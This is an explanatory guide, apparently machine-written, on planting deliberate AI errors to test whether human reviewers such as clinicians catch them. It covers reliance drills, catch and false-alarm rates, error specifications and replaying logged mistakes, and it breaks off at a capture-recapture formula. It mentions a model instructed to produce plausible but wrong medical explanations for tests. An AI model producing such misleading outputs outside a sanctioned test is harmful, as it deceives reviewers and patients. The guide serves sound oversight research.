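# How to create realistic AI errors for testing human reviewers

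## What planted errors are and why human oversight is tested with them

Many organisations now let an AI system write the first version of a decision and keep a person to approve it. Take a clinic where patients send in questions through an online portal. A language model drafts each reply, and a doctor reads the draft and then sends it, corrects it or throws it away. The clinic counts on the doctor to stop the bad drafts. (The clinic is an illustration, and every figure attached to it here is made up.)

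Suppose that 990 of every 1,000 drafts are medically sound. A doctor who reads each one carefully will approve about 990, while one who approves them all without reading will approve 1,000. In an afternoon's batch of 50 drafts, there is a 60% chance that all are sound, in which case the two doctors' records will be identical. The clinic could ask a colleague to re-read replies already sent, but at this error rate the colleague would read about a hundred drafts for every mistake among them. It is much quicker to put a draft that the clinic knows to be wrong into the doctor's queue and see whether the doctor catches the mistake.

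A planted error is a wrong AI output that a tester gives to a reviewer, knowing that it is wrong. The reviewer is whoever has the job of approving, correcting or rejecting the outputs. A natural error is a mistake that an AI system made without anyone asking for it or editing it in. An error can be both natural and planted, for example when a tester saves a natural error and later adds it to the reviewer's queue.

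Natural errors in this work are often undramatic. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real portal messages. The AI drafts were often longer than necessary, failed to ask the patient for further information, and included wrong or irrelevant medical details. A skipped question is an omission error, which means the output leaves out something it should contain. For example, a draft that recommends rest and painkillers for a headache without asking whether the pain came on suddenly may contain no false statements.

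Human oversight is tested because reviewers may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when the available evidence contradicts it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes people who routinely rely on a system's output and stop asking whether it might be wrong. Automation bias is hard for an observer to detect because, when a system is good, relying on its output is nearly always right.

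### Catches, false alarms and sensitivity

An output is either correct or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts it or does not, so every review falls into one of four boxes. Say the clinic's doctor goes through 200 drafts, of which 20 are planted errors and 180 are correct (again, made-up figures):

| | Draft is wrong (20) | Draft is correct (180) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor rejects or corrects it | 16 (catches) | 18 (false alarms) |
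| Doctor accepts it | 4 (misses) | 162 (correct approvals) |

The catch rate is the share of planted errors that the reviewer rejects or corrects, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects, here 18 out of 180, or 10%.

A tester needs both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. A doctor who rejects every draft catches every error but also rejects every correct draft, which makes the drafting system useless. Overall accuracy can't replace the two rates, because a doctor who approved all 200 drafts unread would be right 90% of the time without catching any errors.

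Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with telling signals from noise, offers a way to combine the two rates. The theory treats each draft as giving the reviewer some impression of wrongness, which varies from draft to draft. Among correct drafts these impressions follow a bell curve. Among wrong drafts they follow a bell curve of the same width, shifted upwards. The reviewer rejects whatever lies above some personal threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime":

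d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0. If the threshold is a distance c above the centre of the "correct" curve, then z(false-alarm rate) is −c and z(catch rate) is d' − c. Subtracting the first from the second cancels c and leaves d'.

For the doctor in the table, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a d' of 2.12. A more suspicious colleague who catches 95% of the planted errors but also rejects 60% of the correct drafts has a d' of 1.64 − 0.25, or 1.39. The colleague catches more errors but is worse at telling wrong drafts from correct ones. Someone who rejects 99% of all drafts, right or wrong, has a d' of zero. At exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite, so testers with such results have to adjust the counts slightly or collect more reviews. The suspicious colleague may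 still be the better choice for the clinic if a missed error could kill someone and a false alarm takes two minutes, which is a reason to report the two rates alongside d'.

In practice, doctors' responses don't always fit neatly into the table's boxes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots clinicians seldom used the AI drafts, and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. If the clinic counted every edit as a rejection, its false-alarm rate would be close to 100%. It has to separate changes to medical substance from changes to tone or length. This also applies to drafts with planted errors, because a doctor can rewrite half a draft and leave the dangerous sentence unchanged.

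### The reliance drill

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) proposed running such tests routinely in the workplace. In a "reliance drill", an organisation deliberately worsens the output of an AI system that its staff use in their work and watches whether they follow it anyway. Staff who spot and reject the mistake pass, while those who accept it are flagged as possibly over-reliant.

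The newer definition of over-reliance is narrower than the everyday one. A person is over-reliant when they try to follow AI advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. Older measures count how many wrong suggestions a person accepts, or how often people change their answer to match the AI's, but many of these leave out what the person would have done without the AI, which the newer definition requires. Suppose a clinic plants a wrong dose for a rare drug, and a doctor who has never prescribed it lets it through. The doctor might have done no better without the AI, and in that case more scepticism about AI would not obviously help. To distinguish over-reliance from an error the reviewer would have made anyway, a tester needs an unaided baseline, which is how often reviewers get the same cases right when they see no AI recommendation.

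Hunter and colleagues describe a scenario very close to the clinic here, in which doctors approve AI-drafted emails to patients. Roughly one email in a thousand would contain a small amount of inaccurate medical information, and the system would flag any doctor who tried to send it. They assume, without proposing to measure this baseline, that doctors on their own give reliable information, so any mistake that could harm a patient's health makes the draft worse than the doctor's own work. This assumption seems fair for common complaints but weaker for unusual ones.

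Testing reviewers with planted errors is modelled on simulated phishing, in which a company sends its own employees fake scam emails to see who falls for them. Airports have a similar routine for baggage screeners, called threat image projection. Hunter and colleagues regard the reliance drill as a generalisation of simulated phishing and expect it to spread similarly, with large organisations running drills in-house and smaller ones hiring specialists. They concede that the parallel is imperfect. Employees have every reason to distrust a phishing email, which comes from a stranger, but a planted error arrives through a tool their employer has told them to use. This difference matters a good deal for the design of the errors.

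Hunter and colleagues say a planted error cannot be too obvious but must be significant enough to reveal over-reliance. If the error is glaring, a doctor who only skims will catch it, and the clinic will conclude that its checking works. If it is trivial, a doctor who lets it pass may have correctly judged that it was not worth the time. The paper's revision shows how easy it is to misjudge the difficulty. In an earlier version, a model instructed to mislead explained that the average human has three hearts, an error Hunter and colleagues admitted was relatively obvious. In the later version, the question is about a patient with a particular abnormal heart sound. The model names the wrong heart condition and gives a plausible reason that could fool a medical student.

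### What has been tried since

Hunter and colleagues outlined a trial to test whether drills help. At least about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work alone and another with AI assistance. A third would have the same assistance plus a drill, in which they would receive wrong advice on one or two unscored questions and then feedback on how they had done. Comparing the groups would show whether the drill reduced over-reliance and whether it also made students reject good advice. No report of such a trial seems to have appeared, so the claim that drills improve checking remains a proposal.

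Researchers have made more progress in using wrong outputs to measure how well people check. The study closest to the clinic example is by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and looked at whether the physicians removed the errors before "sending" the replies, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts with no edits at all, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately. Medical Economics adds that all but one of them sent at least one reply containing an error.

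If 13 to 15 is the range across the four errors, the catch rate was between 25% and 35%. It also follows that for each error, several physicians edited the draft but left the mistake in, so edits are not reliable evidence of checking. Asking reviewers for their opinion would not have revealed the problem either, since 75% of the participants said they found the drafts safe. The exact percentages may not apply to a working inbox, because the study was a small simulation in a single hospital system, with errors in more than a fifth of the drafts.

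*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found more favourable results in court work. It compared people working with and without an AI assistant as they reviewed default judgments, which are rulings against a party who never responded to the claim. Much as Hunter and colleagues do, it defined over-reliance as cases where assisted reviewers followed an incorrect recommendation on a requirement that unassisted reviewers had judged correctly. There were few such cases for any one requirement, though they occurred across requirements, and users caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The assistant also did better than unassisted reviewers on every requirement, and people gained more by adopting its correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones. A drill that taught these reviewers to distrust the assistant in general would probably have made their work worse.

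A catch rate depends on both the reviewers and the errors they are given. The two studies used different tasks and different errors, so they don't show that physicians check less carefully than people who review court cases. The same caution applies to the many laboratory experiments that give people bad AI advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists several, including wrong predictions with explanations attached in a maze-solving task, faulty advice on questions from the American law school admission test, and an AI-generated customer persona that made up an answer to a question it had no data on. These errors differ in how hard they are to catch, and a percentage alone doesn't show that difficulty.

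### What regulators ask for

Regulators are becoming interested in whether human review is real, but none of the rules below requires an organisation to plant errors.

The most direct reference is in *Human review*, part of the British ICO's guidance for auditing AI systems. It suggests that organisations try "mystery shopping", in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". This almost certainly means providing misleading information to see *whether* the human disagrees, because the next sentence gives the purpose as ensuring that the reviewer's input is meaningful. Read literally, the wording has organisations mislead reviewers after they have disagreed. The suggestion is listed under "Options to consider". It is not in the separate list of ways to meet the regulator's expectations, which includes keeping a log of when and why reviewers override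 the AI and giving reviewers a manageable caseload.

The legal background gives organisations a stronger reason to care. UK law attaches extra conditions to significant decisions about people that involve no meaningful human involvement, and the draft guidance in ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps to that test under the recently amended law. Older guidance from the ICO warns that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. That puts the owner of an accurate system in an awkward position, because careful reviewers of an accurate system will also agree with it routinely. A record of planted errors caught is one of the few things that could show the difference. Organisations' own impressions are a poor substitute: when the ICO looked at automated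 recruitment tools, most employers believed that their staff were meaningfully involved, and the evidence indicated that they were not. (Whether a reply to a patient is a "significant decision" at all will depend on what the reply decides.)

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. This is a modest requirement, since a doctor can know about automation bias and still approve a wrong draft at the end of a long day. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes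 of the bias.

Article 14 does not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it, according to the amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives medical devices as an example of such products. The clinic's drafting tool would most likely come under the later date, if it counts as a medical device at all.

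### Where the errors come from

An organisation that wants to test its reviewers can collect mistakes that real AI systems have made, ask experts to write errors, or have a language model generate them. It should check three things before adding an error to the review queue. The output must be wrong, or the test will penalise reviewers for being right. The error must not be so obvious that someone who is barely reading would catch it. And nothing else about the output, such as odd phrasing or unusual length, should reveal that it is a test, because a reviewer who has learned to spot planted errors by such signs may still miss natural ones.

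## Deciding which mistakes to plant

Before creating an error, the tester should write an error specification that gives the error's type, severity and location, the evidence that exposes it, the correct version, and what the reviewer must do to get credit for catching it. Writing this first stops the tester from seeing the result and then deciding whether an ambiguous edit was good enough.

Suppose a patient at the clinic takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and asks what to take for a sore knee. Ibuprofen would be a bad suggestion, because together with warfarin it raises the risk of serious bleeding. A specification for this error could look like this:

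| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Inserted falsehood: unsafe drug recommendation |
| Severity | High: could cause serious bleeding |
| Location | One sentence in the second paragraph of the reply |
| Evidence available to the doctor | Warfarin is on the medication list shown beside the draft |
| Correct version | Recommends paracetamol at a normal dose and warns against ibuprofen |
| Counts as a catch | The doctor removes the ibuprofen advice, or rejects the draft and gives this as the reason |
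| Counts as a miss | The doctor sends the reply with the ibuprofen advice still in it, whatever else has changed |

The doctor has to give a reason for rejecting a draft because rejection alone is weak evidence that they noticed the error. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,570 AI drafts at Stanford Health Care and found that clinicians had left 1,438 of them unused. A doctor who discarded drafts at that rate would reject most of the ones with planted errors without noticing the errors.

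The evidence field guards against planting errors that nobody could catch. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked radiologists to find mistakes in written reports without showing them the scans. The radiologists could spot an injury placed on the left in one section and on the right in the next, but they would have had no way to detect one placed on the wrong side in both.

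### Types and severity

A clinic can use a published list of error types. Chen and colleagues built one for AI-drafted patient messages. Physicians and researchers drew up 37 error codes, then a language model applied them to 1,000 real messages and proposed 13 more where none fitted. After a physician reviewed and reorganised the list, it had 59 codes in five domains, including clinical reasoning and privacy. Other projects use far fewer. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a study protocol, sets out seven categories, including factual errors, omissions and contradictions. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, used four.

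The shorter lists are more practical for testing people. Planting five errors for each of 59 codes would require 295 errors. The clinic would have to process 295,000 emails to use them all at the rate Hunter and colleagues imagine for reliance drills, which is one email in a thousand. The clinic can record the fine-grained code in each specification and still report results for four or five broad types.

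Severity needs its own field because how wrong a text looks says little about how much harm it could do. A misplaced decimal point in a dose changes one character but can harm a patient, while a paragraph about the wrong vaccine might harm nobody. In the pilot of note-drafting software, physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 by how much it could harm the patient if uncorrected. A clinic planting a few dozen errors could manage with three levels, since adding more would leave fewer errors at each level.

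The ibuprofen advice is a falsehood, and the doctor can see it on the screen. The case could test an omission instead if the patient also mentioned that the knee swelled up after a fall. In someone on warfarin, this could be bleeding into the joint, which needs prompt examination. A draft that recommended only paracetamol and rest would be dangerous because it left out the examination. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, points out that to catch an omission, the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. Omissions may therefore be harder to catch than falsehoods, and a test made up entirely of falsehoods could make the doctor look more careful than they are. The specification for an omission has to name the missing item, because every reply leaves something out.

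An AI system can also be too alarming or too reassuring. A draft that sends a patient with an ordinary cold to the emergency department is a false positive, and one that tells the patient with the swollen knee to rest is a false negative. (These terms describe the AI's errors, not the reviewer's false alarms.) If the clinic plants only false negatives, a doctor who adds an urgent appointment to every reply will catch them all without reading anything. Planting some false positives would expose that habit. They are harder to score, though, because a doctor may notice an unnecessary referral and leave it in as a precaution.

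### How far from the right answer

A wrong answer can be very close to the right one or unrelated to it. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested how much the difference matters. They asked 450 people in Germany to review a simulated social media feed of twelve posts, two of them illegal, and report the illegal ones under the right provision of German criminal law. A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw one suggested provision with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions. In both AI groups, the AI favoured the right provision for one illegal post and a deliberately wrong one for the other.

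There were three kinds of wrong suggestion. For a post that incited hatred, a "near miss" was the neighbouring offence of incitement to crime. An "overbreadth" error was a related but overly broad provision, such as insult. An "out-of-scope" error was a legally irrelevant provision, such as data forgery. In the warfarin case, a near miss might be advice to take a low dose of ibuprofen with food for a few days. Overbroad advice would be to avoid all painkillers, and an out-of-scope reply would be instructions for renewing the warfarin prescription.

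Near misses reduced accuracy the most and out-of-scope errors the least. The odds of choosing the right provision were about 2.7 times as high after an overbreadth error as after a near miss, and about 10 times as high after an out-of-scope error. If, hypothetically, 25% of people chose correctly after a near miss, about 47% would do so after an overbreadth error and about 78% after an out-of-scope error. These estimates are rough because only about 100 people saw each kind of error, and the 95% confidence interval for the larger ratio runs from about 4 to 28. The participants were members of the public, and lawyers might be better at telling neighbouring offences apart.

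The way the AI presented its advice also made a large difference. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a single suggestion chose the right provision 46% of the time, compared with 74% of the time for those who saw arguments on several provisions. Seeing several arguments helped much less with out-of-scope errors, which people with a single suggestion already handled fairly well. The clinic's doctor gets one finished draft, which is closer to the single suggestion.

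Sekwenz and colleagues say that their three kinds of error are not ranked by severity. In the warfarin case, the near miss is probably both the hardest to notice and the most dangerous, while the reply about prescriptions is useless but fairly harmless. A clinic that planted only out-of-scope errors would learn little more than whether its doctors were reading the drafts at all.

### Which errors should count as failures

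A tester also has to decide whether a doctor fails by approving any error, or only one that makes the draft worse than what the doctor would have written alone. If the aim is to measure over-reliance as Hunter and colleagues define it, only the second kind of error counts.

Hunter and colleagues suggest starting from the organisation's priorities. If a person with enough time would get the task entirely right, and a small slip would ruin the result, any error counts. If speed also matters, a slightly inaccurate draft that arrives at once may be better than an accurate one that takes ten minutes, and managers have to judge how bad an error must be before the faster draft is no longer better. When managers can't set this threshold in advance, Hunter and colleagues recommend planting mistakes of varying severity, then asking whether the organisation is comfortable with the ones reviewers missed.

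Their rule for patient emails, under which any potentially harmful mistake counts, works well for the ibuprofen but is harder to apply to omissions. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit that found six omissions and one fabrication in 50 AI-drafted notes. For each omission, the auditors checked the notes that six physicians had written by hand for the same case. Of these 36 notes, 21 left out the same item. The researchers took this to suggest that the missing items were minor, but some may have been important items that doctors often forget. Either way, a doctor who approves a draft with such a gap may be doing no worse than they would without AI. By contrast, all but the least experienced of the six physicians removed the fabrication, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied.

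The clinic may still care about things doctors often miss without AI, since a bleeding joint is just as dangerous even if doctors often forget to ask about it. The clinic could reasonably count every missed high-severity error as a failure of checking, but call it over-reliance only if doctors usually get that point right unaided. It could ignore low-severity errors that doctors often make themselves. It should write its rule into the specification before the test begins.

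### Matching the natural mix

A catch rate is an average over the errors in the test, so it depends on how many there are of each type. If the clinic wants to know what share of real mistakes its doctors catch, it should plant each type of error in roughly the same proportion as it occurs in real work.

In Shen and colleagues' study, the mix of planted errors was very different from the mix of real ones. Clinical experts planted 127 errors in 100 of 200 emergency radiology reports, all written by people. Radiologists read half of the 200 reports. That half contained 64 planted errors, of which 18 (28%) were side confusions, such as left for right, and 12 (19%) were omissions. The researchers then ran a language model over 800 consecutive real reports, and senior radiologists confirmed 117 of the errors it flagged. Omissions were the most common type, with 56 (48%), and side confusions the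 least common, with 6 (5%).

The real-world count leaves out errors the model missed. These misses probably don't explain why side confusions were so rare, because the same model with the same prompt caught 16 of the 18 planted ones. They may have somewhat inflated the share of omissions, since the model caught all 12 planted omissions but only 4 of 8 wrongly inserted words or phrases.

The mix of error types affects a reader's score. One of the radiologists caught all 18 side confusions but only 8 of the 12 omissions, and 70% of the errors overall. If omissions and side confusions had appeared in their real-world proportions, with the other types unchanged relative to one another, the radiologist would have scored about 63%. This figure is mainly illustrative because the test included only 12 omissions.

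An organisation can get the mix wrong even if it plants nothing but natural errors. Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, had seven language models write Python classes, which are self-contained units of code. Some of the tasks came from a set of 100 handmade exercises and others from 400 classes in real projects. Half of the real classes were old enough that the models had probably seen them in training, and half were too new. The models achieved 84–89% correctness on the exercises and 25–34% on the real classes, and they failed in different ways:

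| Type of error | What went wrong | Handmade exercises | Older real projects | Newer real projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssertionError | The code ran but failed a check on its result | 71.8% | 5.3% | 17.6% |
| NameError | The code used a name that nothing had defined | 14.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| TypeError | The code used the wrong kind of data | 2.3% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| AttributeError | The code used a feature that an object lacked | 2.1% | 49.4% | 45.7% |

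The models made all of these errors on their own, and only the exercises were artificial. Part of the difference may come from how the tests work, since a program that crashes on a missing attribute never reaches the check that would have shown its answer was wrong. But a test for human code reviewers built from the failed exercises would have been full of logic mistakes, when the models' errors in real projects were mostly code that didn't fit the objects and data around it. A clinic that collects mistakes from replies to tidy, imaginary patient messages could have the same problem.

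The clinic should therefore count errors in drafts that answer real messages, with a separate count for each kind of message. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, an analysis of AI replies in primary care, found shortcomings in gathering information in 37% of replies to general messages but only 13% of replies to clerical ones. The count also depends on who does it. In a sample of 100 drafts, Chen and colleagues' physician found communication problems in 16, while the basic version of their automated checker flagged 37. Counts also go out of date when the vendor changes the model.

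### Making room for rare, dangerous errors

A good reason to depart from the natural mix is that the worst errors may be too rare to show up in a test that follows it. Say the clinic has a log of 200 natural errors (again, made-up figures), of which four could have killed or seriously injured someone. A test with 40 planted errors in the same proportions would contain about one of these, and with only one, the doctor's catch rate for dangerous errors would be either 0% or 100%. Yet these errors may matter more than all the others combined. If each does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the four account for about two-thirds of the total harm.

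Chen and colleagues' results add some support. Drafts that clinicians used had 0.27 errors each on average, compared with 0.69 in those they discarded. But a few subtle clinical errors, such as failing to direct a patient to more urgent care, were relatively more common in the used drafts. This would make sense if clinicians discarded drafts with obvious errors but let subtle errors through. The evidence is thin, because the used drafts had only 36 errors in total, the differences were around one percentage point or less, and the automated checker that counted the errors often disagreed with a physician. Chen and colleagues also found few or no examples of some rare but clinically meaningful errors in 1,000 messages.

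Stratified sampling lets the clinic have both. It divides the errors into groups, called strata, and decides how many to plant from each. Here it reserves ten places for dangerous errors and shares out the other thirty in proportion to the log:

| Group | In the log (200) | Proportional test (40) | Stratified test (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to ask a needed question | 110 | 22 | 17 |
| Irrelevant or slightly wrong detail | 60 | 12 | 9 |
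| Wrong advice, moderate harm | 26 | 5 | 4 |
| Dangerous | 4 | 1 | 10 |

The clinic can then report a catch rate for each group, and weight the groups by how often they occur naturally to get a single figure for everyday work. But if a doctor catches eight of the ten dangerous errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%, so the clinic might pool results across doctors before drawing conclusions about this group.

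Over-sampling can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Shen and colleagues warn that their readers may have learned from seeing similar errors repeatedly. If all ten of the clinic's dangerous errors were drug interactions, the doctor might start checking every medication list and still overlook the swollen knee. The ten errors should therefore vary as much as the real dangers do.

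## Reusing mistakes that real AI systems have made

Testers can get an error that fits a specification by finding one that an AI system has already made. Because the model wrote the text, they don't have to imitate its style or guess whether it could make such a mistake. In a replay, the tester saves the wrong output and later shows it to a reviewer who has not seen it before.

### Finding and saving the errors

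The clinic can look for real AI mistakes in three places. A correction log keeps each AI draft beside the reply the doctor sent. Incident reports describe mistakes that reached a patient or nearly did. In an audit, someone rereads a sample of drafts, including those nobody complained about.

Correction logs are easy to collect, but many of the changes in them have nothing to do with errors. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a 16-week trial in which 100 Dutch-speaking clinicians sent 919 messages. They started from the AI draft for 529 of these, and only 227 of the 529 replies kept more than a tenth of the suggested text. In one case, a patient who had had norovirus needed to send in a stool sample. The draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms, while the clinician advised four weeks and added good wishes. It is unclear from the log whether the extra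 week corrected a mistake or was just more cautious. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists edit distance, which measures how much of a text has changed, as a common metric, but it doesn't help here because it would count the good wishes as a bigger change than the switch from three weeks to four.

A difference between the draft and the reply is therefore only a possible error. Before using it, the clinic has to confirm that the draft was wrong by checking it against something other than the doctor's edit, such as the medication list, a clinical guideline or the judgement of independent specialists.

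The clinic should then save the draft's exact text, together with the patient's message and whatever else the doctor could see at the time. If a patient started taking warfarin a week after the draft recommended ibuprofen, the draft may have been fine when the model wrote it and would look wrong only beside today's medication list. The clinic should also record the model version, the instructions the model received, and who caught the error, if anyone did. It should show the saved draft to a different doctor, because the one who corrected the original may remember it.

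Each saved error also contains part of a patient's medical record. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, removed names, ages, sexes, dates, patient numbers and the names of doctors and institutions from the reports they studied. They gave each report a random ID and kept the file linking IDs to patients in a restricted system inside the institution. Ethics boards at both hospitals approved the study and waived patient consent. A clinic that runs tests on its own staff would need its own legal basis for using the records.

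Patient messages are harder to anonymise than radiology reports, because people mention their jobs, relatives and home towns in passing. Removing too much can ruin the test, because a doctor can't tell that a dose is too high for an 85-year-old if the age is missing. The clinic could instead change the age to 84 and invent a new name, then check that the dose is still too high.

### Replaying false alarms to radiologists

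Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, showed nine radiologists real errors made by mdbrain, a commercial program that marks possible aneurysms on scans. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and one in the brain can burst and kill. The errors came from an outpatient practice in Munich that used the program routinely. The researchers searched the text of the practice's radiology records and chose ten scans on which the program had marked something harmless, such as a looping blood vessel. Another ten scans had only correct markings. Two senior neuroradiologists agreed on all 20, although only one patient had had the more invasive scan that doctors regard as the gold standard.

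Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the program's markings and once without. For each section of artery, they gave a rating from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present). The table shows how often they gave the falsely marked places a 1:

| Readers (three in each group) | Without AI | With the false marking |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with up to a year of neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
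| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The residents also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 false findings, up from 9 without AI. The drop in the middle group was not statistically significant. With three people in each group, one unusual reader could have changed the results considerably.

Readers working without AI were certain less than two-thirds of the time that there was no aneurysm, so these structures looked slightly suspicious to people too. Anyone who saw only the readings made with AI would have attributed all of the readers' doubt to the program.

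The set-up probably encouraged the readers to rely on the program. Kim and colleagues first showed them five correct markings to build their trust, and told them to look at the AI's findings before the original images. Half of the scans had a false marking, compared with the researchers' estimate of about 16% in practice. The researchers found the false markings with a text search, which only works if the record mentions the error, so a radiologist had probably already recognised each one as false. The study didn't test what happens when the program overlooks an aneurysm.

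### Auditing every report

Wang and colleagues collected 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming, China, over three months. Two senior radiologists independently read every report, so finding an error did not depend on someone having already noticed it. They confirmed at least one error in 4,431 reports, or 4.6%. People, not AI, had written these reports, but a clinic could audit AI drafts in the same way.

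At this hospital, junior radiologists draft the reports and senior ones check them. If the researchers collected the final versions, every error in the set is one that a reviewer missed, unlike the errors in a correction log, which a reviewer caught. The audit was not perfectly reliable. Before the two auditors discussed their disagreements, when one marked a report as containing an error, the other also did about 79% of the time.

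The researchers then gave 300 of the faulty reports, containing 335 errors, to three other radiologists, who had to find every error and put it in one of five categories. The radiologist with ten years of experience classified 223 correctly (67%), the one with six years classified 178 (53%), and the one with three years classified 152 (45%). A radiologist who noticed an error but chose the wrong category received no credit, so the share of errors each one noticed may be higher.

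All 300 reports contained errors, so the study can't provide a false-alarm rate. Some of the difference between the three radiologists could come from how readily they called something an error. Adding a few hundred of the audit's 91,151 reports without a confirmed error would have solved this problem. The readers took about a minute per report, so 300 more would have taken each of them roughly five hours.

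### Letting a live assistant make the mistakes

A third design uses a live AI instead of saved errors. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. The cases were deliberately difficult. An AI assistant listened to 140 of the consultations and displayed possible diagnoses as the doctor and patient talked, and in the other 120 the doctor saw no suggestions.

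The assistant made the mistakes itself, and nobody selected them. After the consultations, three other doctors judged which diagnoses were right, without knowing whether the assistant's diagnoses had been shown. The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 assisted consultations. In 29 of those 51 (57%), the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion.

Some of those doctors might have reached the same wrong diagnosis alone, so the researchers also ran the assistant during the unassisted consultations without showing the doctors its suggestions. The hidden suggestion was wrong in 47 of the 120 consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 19 of those 47 (40%).

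If 40% of cases would have matched without the assistant, about 21 of the 29 matches would have occurred anyway, and only about 8 would be due to the assistant. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (P = .09). After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, it was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −3 to 37), which is compatible with anything from no over-reliance to a great deal of it.

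The hidden suggestions are an imperfect comparison because the visible and hidden mistakes came from somewhat different conversations. When the assistant was visible, it also proposed questions for the doctor to ask, and the patient's answers could affect what it suggested next. A replay avoids this problem because the error is fixed in advance. The clinic could give half its doctors the warfarin patient's message with the frozen draft and the other half the message alone, then count how many in each group recommend ibuprofen.

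The tester also can't control how many errors occur in a live test or what kind they are. But a live test measures the assistant's benefits as well as its harm. After adjustment for the same differences, doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three 75% of the time with the assistant and 62% without it.

### Why logged errors tend to be easy

The main weakness of a correction log is that it contains only errors that somebody caught. If a doctor sends a wrong draft unchanged, the log records it as needing no correction.

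Suppose the clinic's model makes 100 easy errors, which doctors catch 90% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which they catch 20% of the time (made-up figures). The doctors' true catch rate is 55%, and the log will contain only the 90 easy errors and 20 hard ones they caught. If the clinic replays those 110 errors to equally good doctors, they will catch about 81 easy ones and 4 hard ones, or 77%. The clinic would believe its checking was much better than it is, even though every error in the test was real.

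Similarly, in software, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that bugs people had already noticed in AI-written code were easier to catch than bugs that contractors had inserted. Logs probably also contain few omissions, which tend to be harder to notice.

Incident reports, by contrast, include many errors that got past a reviewer. But they cover only mistakes whose consequences came to light. For example, they would not include a patient who took ibuprofen with warfarin but was unharmed.

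### Estimating how many errors nobody found

Capture-recapture, a method that biologists developed to count animals, gives a rough idea of how much a log is missing. A biologist catches some animals, marks them and lets them go, then sets the traps again and counts how many of the second catch are marked. To use the method on errors, the clinic would ask two doctors to check the same batch of drafts independently. If the first finds n1 errors, the second finds n2, and m errors are on both lists, the estimated total is:

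N = n1 × n2 / m

Say the first doctor finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second doctor found half of the first doctor's 40. If the second doctor also found half of all the errors, those 30 are half of the total, so there are about 60.

| | Second doctor found it | Second doctor missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor found it | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| First doctor missed it | 10 | 10 (estimated) | 20 |
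| Total | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Together the doctors found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, which leaves about 10 that neither found.

With counts this small, the estimate is rough. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which used the method to estimate how many cases of the disease two reporting systems had missed, gives a version for small samples devised by the statistician Chapman:

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

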